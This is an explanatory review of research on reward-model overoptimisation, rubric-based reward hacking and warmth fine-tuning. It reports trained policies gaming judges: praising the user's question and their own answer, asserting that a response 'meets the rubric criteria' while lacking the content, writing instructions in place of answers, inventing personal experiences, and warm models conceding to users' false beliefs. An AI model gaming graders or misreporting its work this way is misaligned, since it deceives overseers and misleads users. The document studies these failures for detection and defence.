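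The evidence on real reward models is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used one open reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, and the scores looked roughly bell-shaped. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested many reward models on mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Declines were rare and occurred only in coding. But the pools had only 32 responses per prompt, and software could check the answers, so the result may not apply to warmth.

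Gui and colleagues did cause a clear failure in a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem. When one reward model received the question with each answer, the share of top-scoring answers that were correct peaked at n = 64. When it received only the answers, the share peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by about 6 percentage points at n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept a place for the question and masked its text, so the unfamiliar input format may have done more harm than the missing information. The failure therefore may not apply to SocioT Warmth, even though it also scores a response without the user's message.

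### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements of overoptimisation, the point at which a higher proxy score starts to mean a worse response. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the reference scores. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models' scores to select responses or train a language model, and checked the results with the large reward model.

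The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this curve:

reference score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The reference score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.00 with about 147 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with 60,000. A similar formula, with log d in place of the second d, fitted the results for reinforcement learning.

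Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a decline, so the researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

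These experiments used models from 2022, and their reference score came from another reward model, which could share the small models' mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found the pattern in policies trained directly on preference pairs, fitting Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to them with GPT-4's judgments as the reference.

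Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the reference score at the best n for each reward model. This peak score grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that range. A developer with a poor warmth reward model could therefore gain little from collecting many more comparisons of the same kind. A model produced the labels, which covered general chat requests, so the exact rate could differ for human judgements of warmth.

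### Softer ways to choose

The simplest protection is a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which draws the winner at random but favours high scores:

probability of choosing a response ∝ e^(λ × score)

With λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four replies in the running example, λ = 5 gives A and B a 43% chance each, D 14% and C 1%. With λ = 1, A and B have 31% each, D 25% and C 14%. A lower λ limits the damage from a badly overrated reply, but it can't distinguish A from B, and in this example it makes the empty reply D more likely.

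HedgeTune looks for the n or λ at which true quality peaks. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy score wrong only for the top 5%. When n was about 50 or more, true quality was about 10% higher with soft best-of-n and a well-chosen λ than with ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune requires true scores for a sample of responses, which for warmth would mean human ratings or a much better judge model.

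Khalaf and colleagues state that as the number of candidates grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that it changes direction no more often than the curve relating a response's score rank to its true quality. The weaker result seems safer, because warmth in the stock-phrase example rises, falls and rises again, even if it is capped at some extreme value, as Khalaf and colleagues' theorem requires. Gui and colleagues advise developers not to assume that quality will keep rising beyond the number of candidates they have tested.

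Other methods adapt the selection rule to the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt, and chooses more cautiously when it is heavy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several reward models and adjusts their weights to reduce reward hacking. Averaging several warmth judges in a similar way would help with errors that differ between them, but not with a bias toward flattery that they all share.

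### Telling excellent responses from great ones

Most of a scorer's judgements don't affect which response is chosen. With 16 candidates, the chosen response comes from the top 10% of the policy's responses by score 81% of the time, so it hardly matters whether the judge model can rank poor replies, such as a rude one and a dull one. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), later presented at ICLR 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues centre their account of overoptimisation on the highest-scoring responses. They calculated how an idealised policy performs when the proxy score ranks some responses in reverse. If the score reversed the best responses, the policy did well at first and then collapsed as training optimised harder for the score. If the score ranked only the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest, the policy still came close to the best possible result.

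Rubrics are weak at separating the best responses, because excellent and merely great responses often meet the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics, then compared which response in each pair the rubrics scored higher with GPT-4.1's own choice. The initial rubrics matched its choices on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below half because the researchers counted ties as wrong.

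To improve the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 identify what distinguished two strong responses, then turned the difference into new or revised criteria. In one medical example, two responses tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds with pairs of great responses, agreement on the stronger model's responses rose to 49.2%.

The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. On health questions, the model trained with the initial rubrics beat a stronger Qwen model 21.7% of the time, while the one trained with rubrics refined on a diverse set of great responses beat it 34.4% of the time. The refined rubrics also delayed overoptimisation during longer training, but didn't prevent it.

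GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. The researchers chose this setup to keep differences in taste out of the comparison, but it means the win rates show better agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with people. The results also provide little evidence about warmth, since only 0.5% of the refinements on health questions concerned tone or the quality of communication. The same procedure could compare two kind replies and add a criterion for what makes one kinder. But a judge model might not apply such a subtle criterion reliably, since even experts often disagree about whether a reply shows understanding.

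### What decides between A and B

A and B tie on the four-criterion rubric, so best-of-n doesn't favor the safe one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reduces ties by using the pattern of verdicts rather than only the total. This could separate D from a reply that lacks a friendly address, since both score 0.78 for different reasons, but it can't separate A from B, which get the same verdict on every criterion.

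If the software breaks ties at random, the user has an even chance of getting the dangerous reply. Random errors by the judge model have much the same effect. If the judge model gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, each reply has about a 19% chance of losing its perfect score, and a reply that keeps its score is chosen over one that loses it. The user could get A on one run and B on the next with the same rubric and candidates.

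A preference that the rubric doesn't mention is more worrying than noise, because it can decide every tie the same way. A developer might break ties with a general reward model, or by asking a judge model which reply sounds warmer. If that model even slightly favours replies that agree with the user, B wins every tie. Breaking ties with a separate accuracy score would favour A, but it wouldn't help if the judge model had already scored A a point too low, because there would be no tie to break. It would be safer to remove candidates with dangerous advice before comparing the rest for warmth.

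## How trained models raise rubric scores without the intended quality

Best-of-n selection can only choose among replies the policy already generates. Training changes the policy, so a habit that first appeared in one reply in a hundred can end up in most replies.

A policy can gain points it hasn't earned in two ways. The judge model may award points for a criterion the response doesn't meet, as it would if it counted response C's "Consult a doctor or pharmacist" as an offer of support. Or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important, which is how response B scored 1.00 while recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. A stronger judge model would correct only C's score.

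Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately in medicine and science. The evidence about tone comes from other experiments.

### When the judge model gives credit too easily

The Scale AI researchers used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs with the same settings. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts, and the other two used 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge model and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 92% of criteria, well above GPT-4o-mini's rate in either field.

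When the training score rises, the policy may be improving, or it may be collecting more undeserved credit, or both. To separate the two, the researchers tested the policy every 25 training steps on the same 300 prompts. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share of the new credit:

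exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a judge model newly credits a reply with 3 points for acknowledging the user's feeling, 2 for friendly address and 2 for offering support, and every panel member rejects the credit for offering support. The exploitation rate is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. If even one panel member had accepted that credit, the rate would be zero, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

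With GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the new credit was for things that the panel unanimously said the responses hadn't done. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times the size as the policy, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

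The starting values of 39% and 63% mostly reflect the weak judge's ordinary errors, so the increase from those values is better evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the errors. But part of the increase could have occurred without exploitation. Once a policy reliably meets the easier criteria, they no longer count as new, and random errors may account for a larger share of the remaining new credit. There was no such increase in the runs with the strong judge, but those policies were still improving and had more genuine credit left to gain.

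Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. This rise and fall resembles what Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, although the fall here is much milder.

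Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied. In the other 29%, the response was about the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

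A judge model could plausibly make each error with a warmth rubric. It might give a reply that says "I'm so sorry" credit for "acknowledges the death and how recent it was". It might also count a gentle tone as an offer of support, or a general remark about grief as a response to this user's grief.

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases where a generic statement earns the same credit as the specific information or action that a criterion requires. This error does particular damage in GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt with each other. Suppose a user mentions a death three weeks ago, and a criterion requires the reply to mention something particular that the user said. If the judge model accepts "I can hear how much you're carrying", that reply scores the same on this criterion as one that mentions the three weeks. If the generic reply also earns an extra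 point on another criterion, it gets the larger advantage, and training makes it more likely.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second measure that doesn't need a judge model. This measure, the self-internalisation gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions.

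At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric and writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Software then calculates how probable the policy finds those same responses when it has the rubric and when it has only the prompt:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric. The expected gap is never above zero. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like the ones it would write if given the rubric.

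In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but the training score was still rising near the end, so a developer who watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop.

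The measure depends on the policy writing good responses when it has the rubric, which it did. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. No trained version came close to 0.75 without the rubric. Much of what the model learned in training was therefore which content to include without being asked. Something similar is probably true of warmth, since most chatbots can write a warm reply when asked.

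The gap can show that a policy has stopped moving towards the rubric, but not that the rubric is poor. Suppose a warmth rubric rewards compliments. A policy with the rubric in its instructions will write compliments, and the gap will close as the policy learns to write them for everyone.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the pairs both with the rubric and without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's detailed counts, which leave out ties, work out at 86.3% and 82.2%.)

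The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model improved and where it got worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger judge model reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 points when the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

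However, the judges who scored "without the rubric" still had criteria. Their instructions listed conciseness as one of the five qualities, directed them to pay special attention to factual errors, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Long answers were likely to do poorly under these instructions, even though some patients might prefer the more complete response. The result therefore shows a conflict between two standards, although the loss of factual correctness is harder to explain as a difference in taste.

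The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. The researchers sorted 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

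Scores for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. One stock sentence can satisfy such a criterion in almost any medical answer, much as "I'm here if you want to talk" can satisfy "offers support". Scores for style and communication, which made up 11.3% of the weight, rose much less, from 54.2% to 59.9%.

The average response also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it wrote more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the problem.

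HealthBench offers some evidence that the balance of criteria matters. Its rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults, and when the researchers tested the same trained policy there, the panel's overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the prompts were different, so the balance of criteria may not explain the small drop.

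The four-criterion warmth rubric from the running example puts 7 of its 9 points on things to include, even with its penalty for unearned praise. Adding penalties is hard because a developer can more easily list kind things a condolence might include than all the ways it might hurt someone.

### What rewards for tone have produced

Developers were rewarding positive tone before rubrics became common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone. A reward model learned from people's choices between possible continuations, and about 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results. When the same team trained models to summarise articles, the models learned to copy whole sentences. The researchers suspected that this exploited the simple rules of thumb people used to judge the summaries.

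A better-known story from the same period is only an anecdote. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer janus recalls Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, saying that a team at OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and that its text eventually turned to a wedding party whatever the prompt. The post includes no transcripts or scores. If the story is accurate, the model had found a very positive subject, but writing about a wedding would not be kind to every reader, such as someone whose mother has just died.

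*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of a policy gaming a rubric for tone. The researchers, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, used more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples to train a Qwen model called Rubicon to write in a more human and emotionally expressive way. One rubric scored each reply from 1 to 5 on its emotional connection with the user, the value of its ideas and the quality of its writing.

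In early training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its scores rose without real improvement. In responses with unusually high scores, it repeatedly opened by praising the user's question and also praised its own answer, for example as well structured and comprehensive.

Huang and colleagues then wrote what they call a Reward Hacking Defense Rubric and used it in all later stages of training. A model checks whether the first sentence praises the user's question, then searches the whole text for praise of the response, including in notes at the end and in bold labels. A response with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits. "This is a great question" counts as opening praise, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the subject instead of the question.

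According to the paper, the defence prevented sudden jumps in the score that had made further training useless, and allowed longer and more stable runs. The paper gives no figures for this and doesn't compare the results with an otherwise identical run without the defence. The finished model improved on its base model, from 73.35 to 79.55 on EQ-Bench 3 and from 77.82 to 81.89 on a creative writing benchmark. But these gains reflect the whole system, not the defence alone, and EQ-Bench relies on a judge model, which might share some preferences with the one used in training.

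In the running example, the defence would probably give response D a zero for "What a brave, beautiful message!", provided the checking model treated the message as a question. It would miss the compliment in response B because that compliment doesn't come in the first sentence and isn't about the question. A policy could also escape the rule by moving its praise to the second sentence. Yet the rule would give a zero to a pharmacist's sensible "Good question, and I'm glad you asked before starting it."

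Style rubrics may also reward a model for inventing personal experiences, as one of Rubicon's showcase replies suggests. Asked "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the original Qwen model said it has no such experiences and invited the user to share theirs. Rubicon described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own experience. The paper presents this as more human-like writing. Its style rubric rewards concrete detail and restrained emotion and treats any hint of artificiality as a significant failure, but it has no criterion for truth. The reply is not obviously restrained either, since it includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache". A policy trained this way might comfort a bereaved user by inventing a bereavement of its own, and nothing in the rubric would penalise it.

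### Claims of having met the rubric

Rubicon's self-praise might have been only a stylistic habit. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how many points a similar habit can earn. They trained small models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before this training, they prepared each small model in one of two ways. In the first, the small model imitated complete answers by a stronger model, which had been given the rubric and told to maximise the score. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers, and the stronger model supplied probabilities for each next token.

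A keyword search flagged responses that mentioned the rubric or contained assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. After 600 steps of rubric-based training, it flagged 75.2% of responses from the policy that had imitated complete answers and 1.7% of those from the other policy.

One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first policy's response stated that it included the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The published excerpt contains no derivation, yet the judge model gave the response a perfect score. The other policy's response, which wrote out formulas, scored 0.648.

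Wang and colleagues had the same judge model rescore the flagged responses, this time requiring it to quote supporting text for each content criterion and give no credit for claims of success alone. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The stricter instructions may account for some of the first policy's drop, since the researchers regraded three quarters of its responses and hardly any of the second policy's. Even so, such a large drop is hard to explain unless many of the answers lacked the required content.

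The false credit also weakened further training. In 41.2% of prompt groups, all eight responses from the first policy received full credit, so the rubric scores in those groups could no longer be used to train the policy to prefer a response with a real derivation over one that only claimed to have one.

The first policy may have picked up the habit before rubric-based training began. The stronger model was told not to mention the rubric, but its answers may still have contained claims of success. The policy would have imitated these claims, and later training would have rewarded them. In a separate run, the researchers changed the preparation by removing the instruction to maximise the score, and a different habit appeared instead. The policy increasingly wrote instructions for an answer, such as "Provide a quantitative example", rather than the answer itself. A search flagged 42.6% of responses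 at step 896, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A policy trained for warmth could claim to care about the user, in sentences such as "I'm saying this with nothing but care for you." A grader can't find out that the care is missing by searching the text, as it could if a reply claimed to include a derivation but didn't. Some readers would believe the claim, and for them the sentence might even make the reply warmer.

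### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors a judge model will make. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers plant the bias themselves. One judge applies the rubric normally. A second checks for a single irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it is present:

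training score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, which shows whether the policy is gaining points from the rubric or the bonus. The experiments tested four biases on a small Qwen model, using medical prompts from HealthBench and prompts about following instructions. Reward hacking was counted as starting at the first step where the bonus contributed noticeably to the average score and the feature it rewarded was common among the highest-scoring responses.

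| Planted bias | Prompts | Start of reward hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and reassuring closings | medical | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Stock closings such as "feel free" | medical | step 91 | 0.91 |
| "Empower" and similar words | instructions | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | instructions | step 301 | 0.86 |
| Praise of its own answer | medical | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Praise of its own answer | instructions | step 478 | 0.53 |
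| Blessings and reassuring closings | instructions | none seen | |
| Three-part format | medical | none seen | |

The odds ratio is calculated from responses in the first 60 steps, before any reward hacking had begun. It divides the odds that a good response contains the feature by the odds that a poor one does, so a ratio above 1 means that good responses are more likely to contain it. For each set of prompts, the higher a feature's ratio, the sooner the policy found it. This is probably because ordinary training reinforces whatever good responses contain, which makes such a feature more common even before the bonus has much effect. The pattern is plausible but not established, since there are only three cases for each set of prompts.

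This pattern would be a problem for warmth scores, because reassuring phrases often accompany good replies and a policy would probably start to overuse them early. But training can reinforce a feature only if the policy already produces it occasionally. CHERRL's developers suspect that this is why blessings never became common in responses to the instruction-following prompts, where they were rare to begin with.

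The tone bias eliminated nearly all of the gain from training. Ordinary training on the medical prompts raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for blessings and reassuring closings raised it only to 43.2. On Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbot ability, the two trained models scored almost the same (10.7 with the bonus and 10.6 without), so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

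A bonus of 0.5 is very large on a rubric scored from 0 to 1, and a real judge model's bias toward kind closings is presumably weaker. The developers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and found that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear. It is unclear whether a much smaller bias would have a noticeable effect.

They then tested whether software could find the start of reward hacking from the training records alone. Their detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing files, received the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the bonus. It compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, counted how often the suspected feature appeared at different training steps, and narrowed down when the feature began to spread.

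The best version of the agent detected all six cases, with a total error of 120 steps. It dated the tone bias to step 75, seven steps late. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six but usually dated them less accurately. One of them labelled the tone bias "warm-closing emoji boilerplate".

Simpler monitors, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, missed all three medical cases. This makes sense for tone, because a reassuring last line looks harmless until a reader notices that nearly every reply now ends the same way. But the successful agent had an easier task than most developers would have, because each run contained only one planted bias and most of the biases left phrases or formats that software could count.

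### Other explanations, and how far the results apply to warmth

CHERRL provides the most direct evidence that a policy can learn the judge model's preferences instead of the intended quality. Its developers added a bonus for an irrelevant feature. The feature became more common in the policy's responses, while the score from the unbiased part of the reward stalled or fell. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of two judge models provides the next best evidence, since the runs in each field used the same prompts and settings. General degradation from long training can't easily explain why the HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge declined while the other policy kept its gains.

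Chance is harder to rule out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of field and judge model only once because of the cost, and a second run with a different random seed might have peaked earlier or later. The repeats with larger policy models make chance alone an unlikely explanation, at least for medicine with the weak judge.

The training judge may also be right when it disagrees with the reference panel. All three panel members might read a criterion too strictly, so that a policy that had really improved would seem to be exploiting the judge. This is a modest worry in medicine and science, because the panel agrees with experts there. Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one particular version of the criteria. On that view, a developer can look for it by scoring the policy with a different but equally reasonable rubric. If the policy has improved in general,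 most of the gain should remain.

For warmth, the main difficulty is the reference panel. The judge models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattery far more often than people did, and a panel of such models might unanimously accept response D. Because the exploitation rate counts only credit that the panel rejects, it would be close to zero while the policy learned to flatter. A low rate would be reassuring only if people had first confirmed that the panel could detect hollow praise.

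A policy may also have less to gain from a warmth rubric. The untrained medical model already met more than half of the style criteria, and a modern chatbot's replies would often get the same score on a simple warmth rubric. Any slight bias in the judge model would then cause most of the remaining differences in score, and the policy could learn that bias.

Extra content would also do a different kind of harm here than in medicine, where longer answers contained more false claims. An extra sentence of sympathy makes no medical claim, so the harm would be that the reply sounds less sincere. A condolence nearly three times as long as it needs to be could meet every criterion and still sound impersonal.

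The two ways of gaining unearned points should also apply to warmth, because they depend on lenient judging and incomplete rubrics, which aren't limited to medicine. The size of the effect is unknown. CHERRL's tone experiment measured medical quality, not how kind the replies seemed, and its developers' own check of the responses didn't include that run. Huang and colleagues mention collecting human feedback on a large scale but don't report the ratings. To find out whether a warmth score is still valid after training, researchers would need blind ratings from readers at several points in the process, alongside the judge model's scores. If both kept rising, the score would still be tracking something readers value. If the readers' ratings levelled off while the score climbed, the policy would be gaining points for warmth without seeming warmer to readers, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' policy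 gained points without a matching improvement in its medical facts.

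## What training for warmth does to accuracy and agreement

A warmth score can also rise because the replies have become warmer, while the model gets worse at something the score doesn't measure, such as accuracy. This differs from gaming the score, because readers' own ratings of warmth would confirm the rise.

The main evidence that this happens in practice comes from the study that Ibrahim and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026.

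### How the researchers made models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. The researchers sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, creative requests and refusals, and sampled equally from each to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every response to sound like the user's closest friend while keeping all the facts. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

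They used the rewrites to fine-tune five models: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the example responses more probable, so the models learned warmth by imitation. The researchers used SocioT Warmth only to track progress, and the training did not maximise it or any other warmth score. The score rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

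People also rated the trained models' outputs as warmer than those of the original models. This check is important because SocioT can be unreliable for single replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compared several scorers with human judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. SocioT matched the human judgement in only 31% of comparisons, while GPT-4o matched it in 78%. Empathy isn't the same as warmth, so SocioT may be more accurate for warmth.

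Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Disinfo (conspiracy theories) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). They used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others.

Each question had 18 versions. Some mentioned the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake, and half included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked the answers. In a sample of 235 responses, it agreed with one human marker on 90% and the other on 86%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 96%.

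### How much accuracy fell

Training for warmth raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions without personal context or a false belief. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot.

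Some of the wrong answers treat settled facts as matters of opinion. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there", although the user hadn't expressed any doubt.

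In the regression that Ibrahim and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint, warm models had an error rate 11.0 percentage points higher than the originals when the user stated a false belief, and 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief. Because much of the gap is present without a false belief, the difference of 3.4 points is a better estimate of how much the training increased sycophancy, in the narrow sense of giving in to a user's mistake.

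The study's abstract gives a much higher range, 10 to 30 percentage points. The preprint's detailed results suggest that this range describes the worse combinations of model and question rather than the average. The table shows the increase in errors, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | False belief | Sad, with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
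| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| **Average** | **6.8** | **11.3** | **8.6** | **14.7** |

The increase was at least 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of five models and 18 versions. Most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The averages here differ slightly from the headline figures, which come from regressions. The 11-point figure also covers every version with a false belief, including those where the user was angry or had a lot at stake.

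The effect of sadness differed between models. It widened the gap considerably for both Llama models and Qwen-32B, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A developer therefore couldn't assume from the average effect that a new model would do worst with sad users, though it would be sensible to test for it.

Rocher and colleagues describe the range in their press release as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the range is in percentage points. GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose from about 8% to 12%, an increase of 4 percentage points, or 50% more mistakes. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the relative increase in the *Nature* study was 60.3%.

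### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the extra errors. They first ran three general tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of ability or weaker refusals therefore can't explain most of the extra errors, and a developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem.

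The warm models' shorter answers could also have raised their error rate, because the judge model gave credit if any part of an answer was right, and shorter answers had fewer chances to earn it. After the researchers adjusted for length, training for warmth still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to be cold by fine-tuning them on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself reduce accuracy.

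This control also partly makes up for the small spot check of 50 rewrites. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold responses from the warm ones, not from the originals. If the warm rewriting had introduced many factual mistakes, the cold responses would probably have inherited them, and the cold models should have become less accurate too.

But comparing warm models with cold ones could exaggerate the harm from warmth, because the directness of a cold style may itself improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama-70B. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because its training was less stable.

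Finally, they gave three of the original models a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for warmth. The prompt sometimes increased errors, but less consistently than fine-tuning did. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that it made Qwen-32B 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions and 10.3 points less accurate when a sad user stated a false belief. Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions but 3.7 points less accurate when the user was sad and mistaken.

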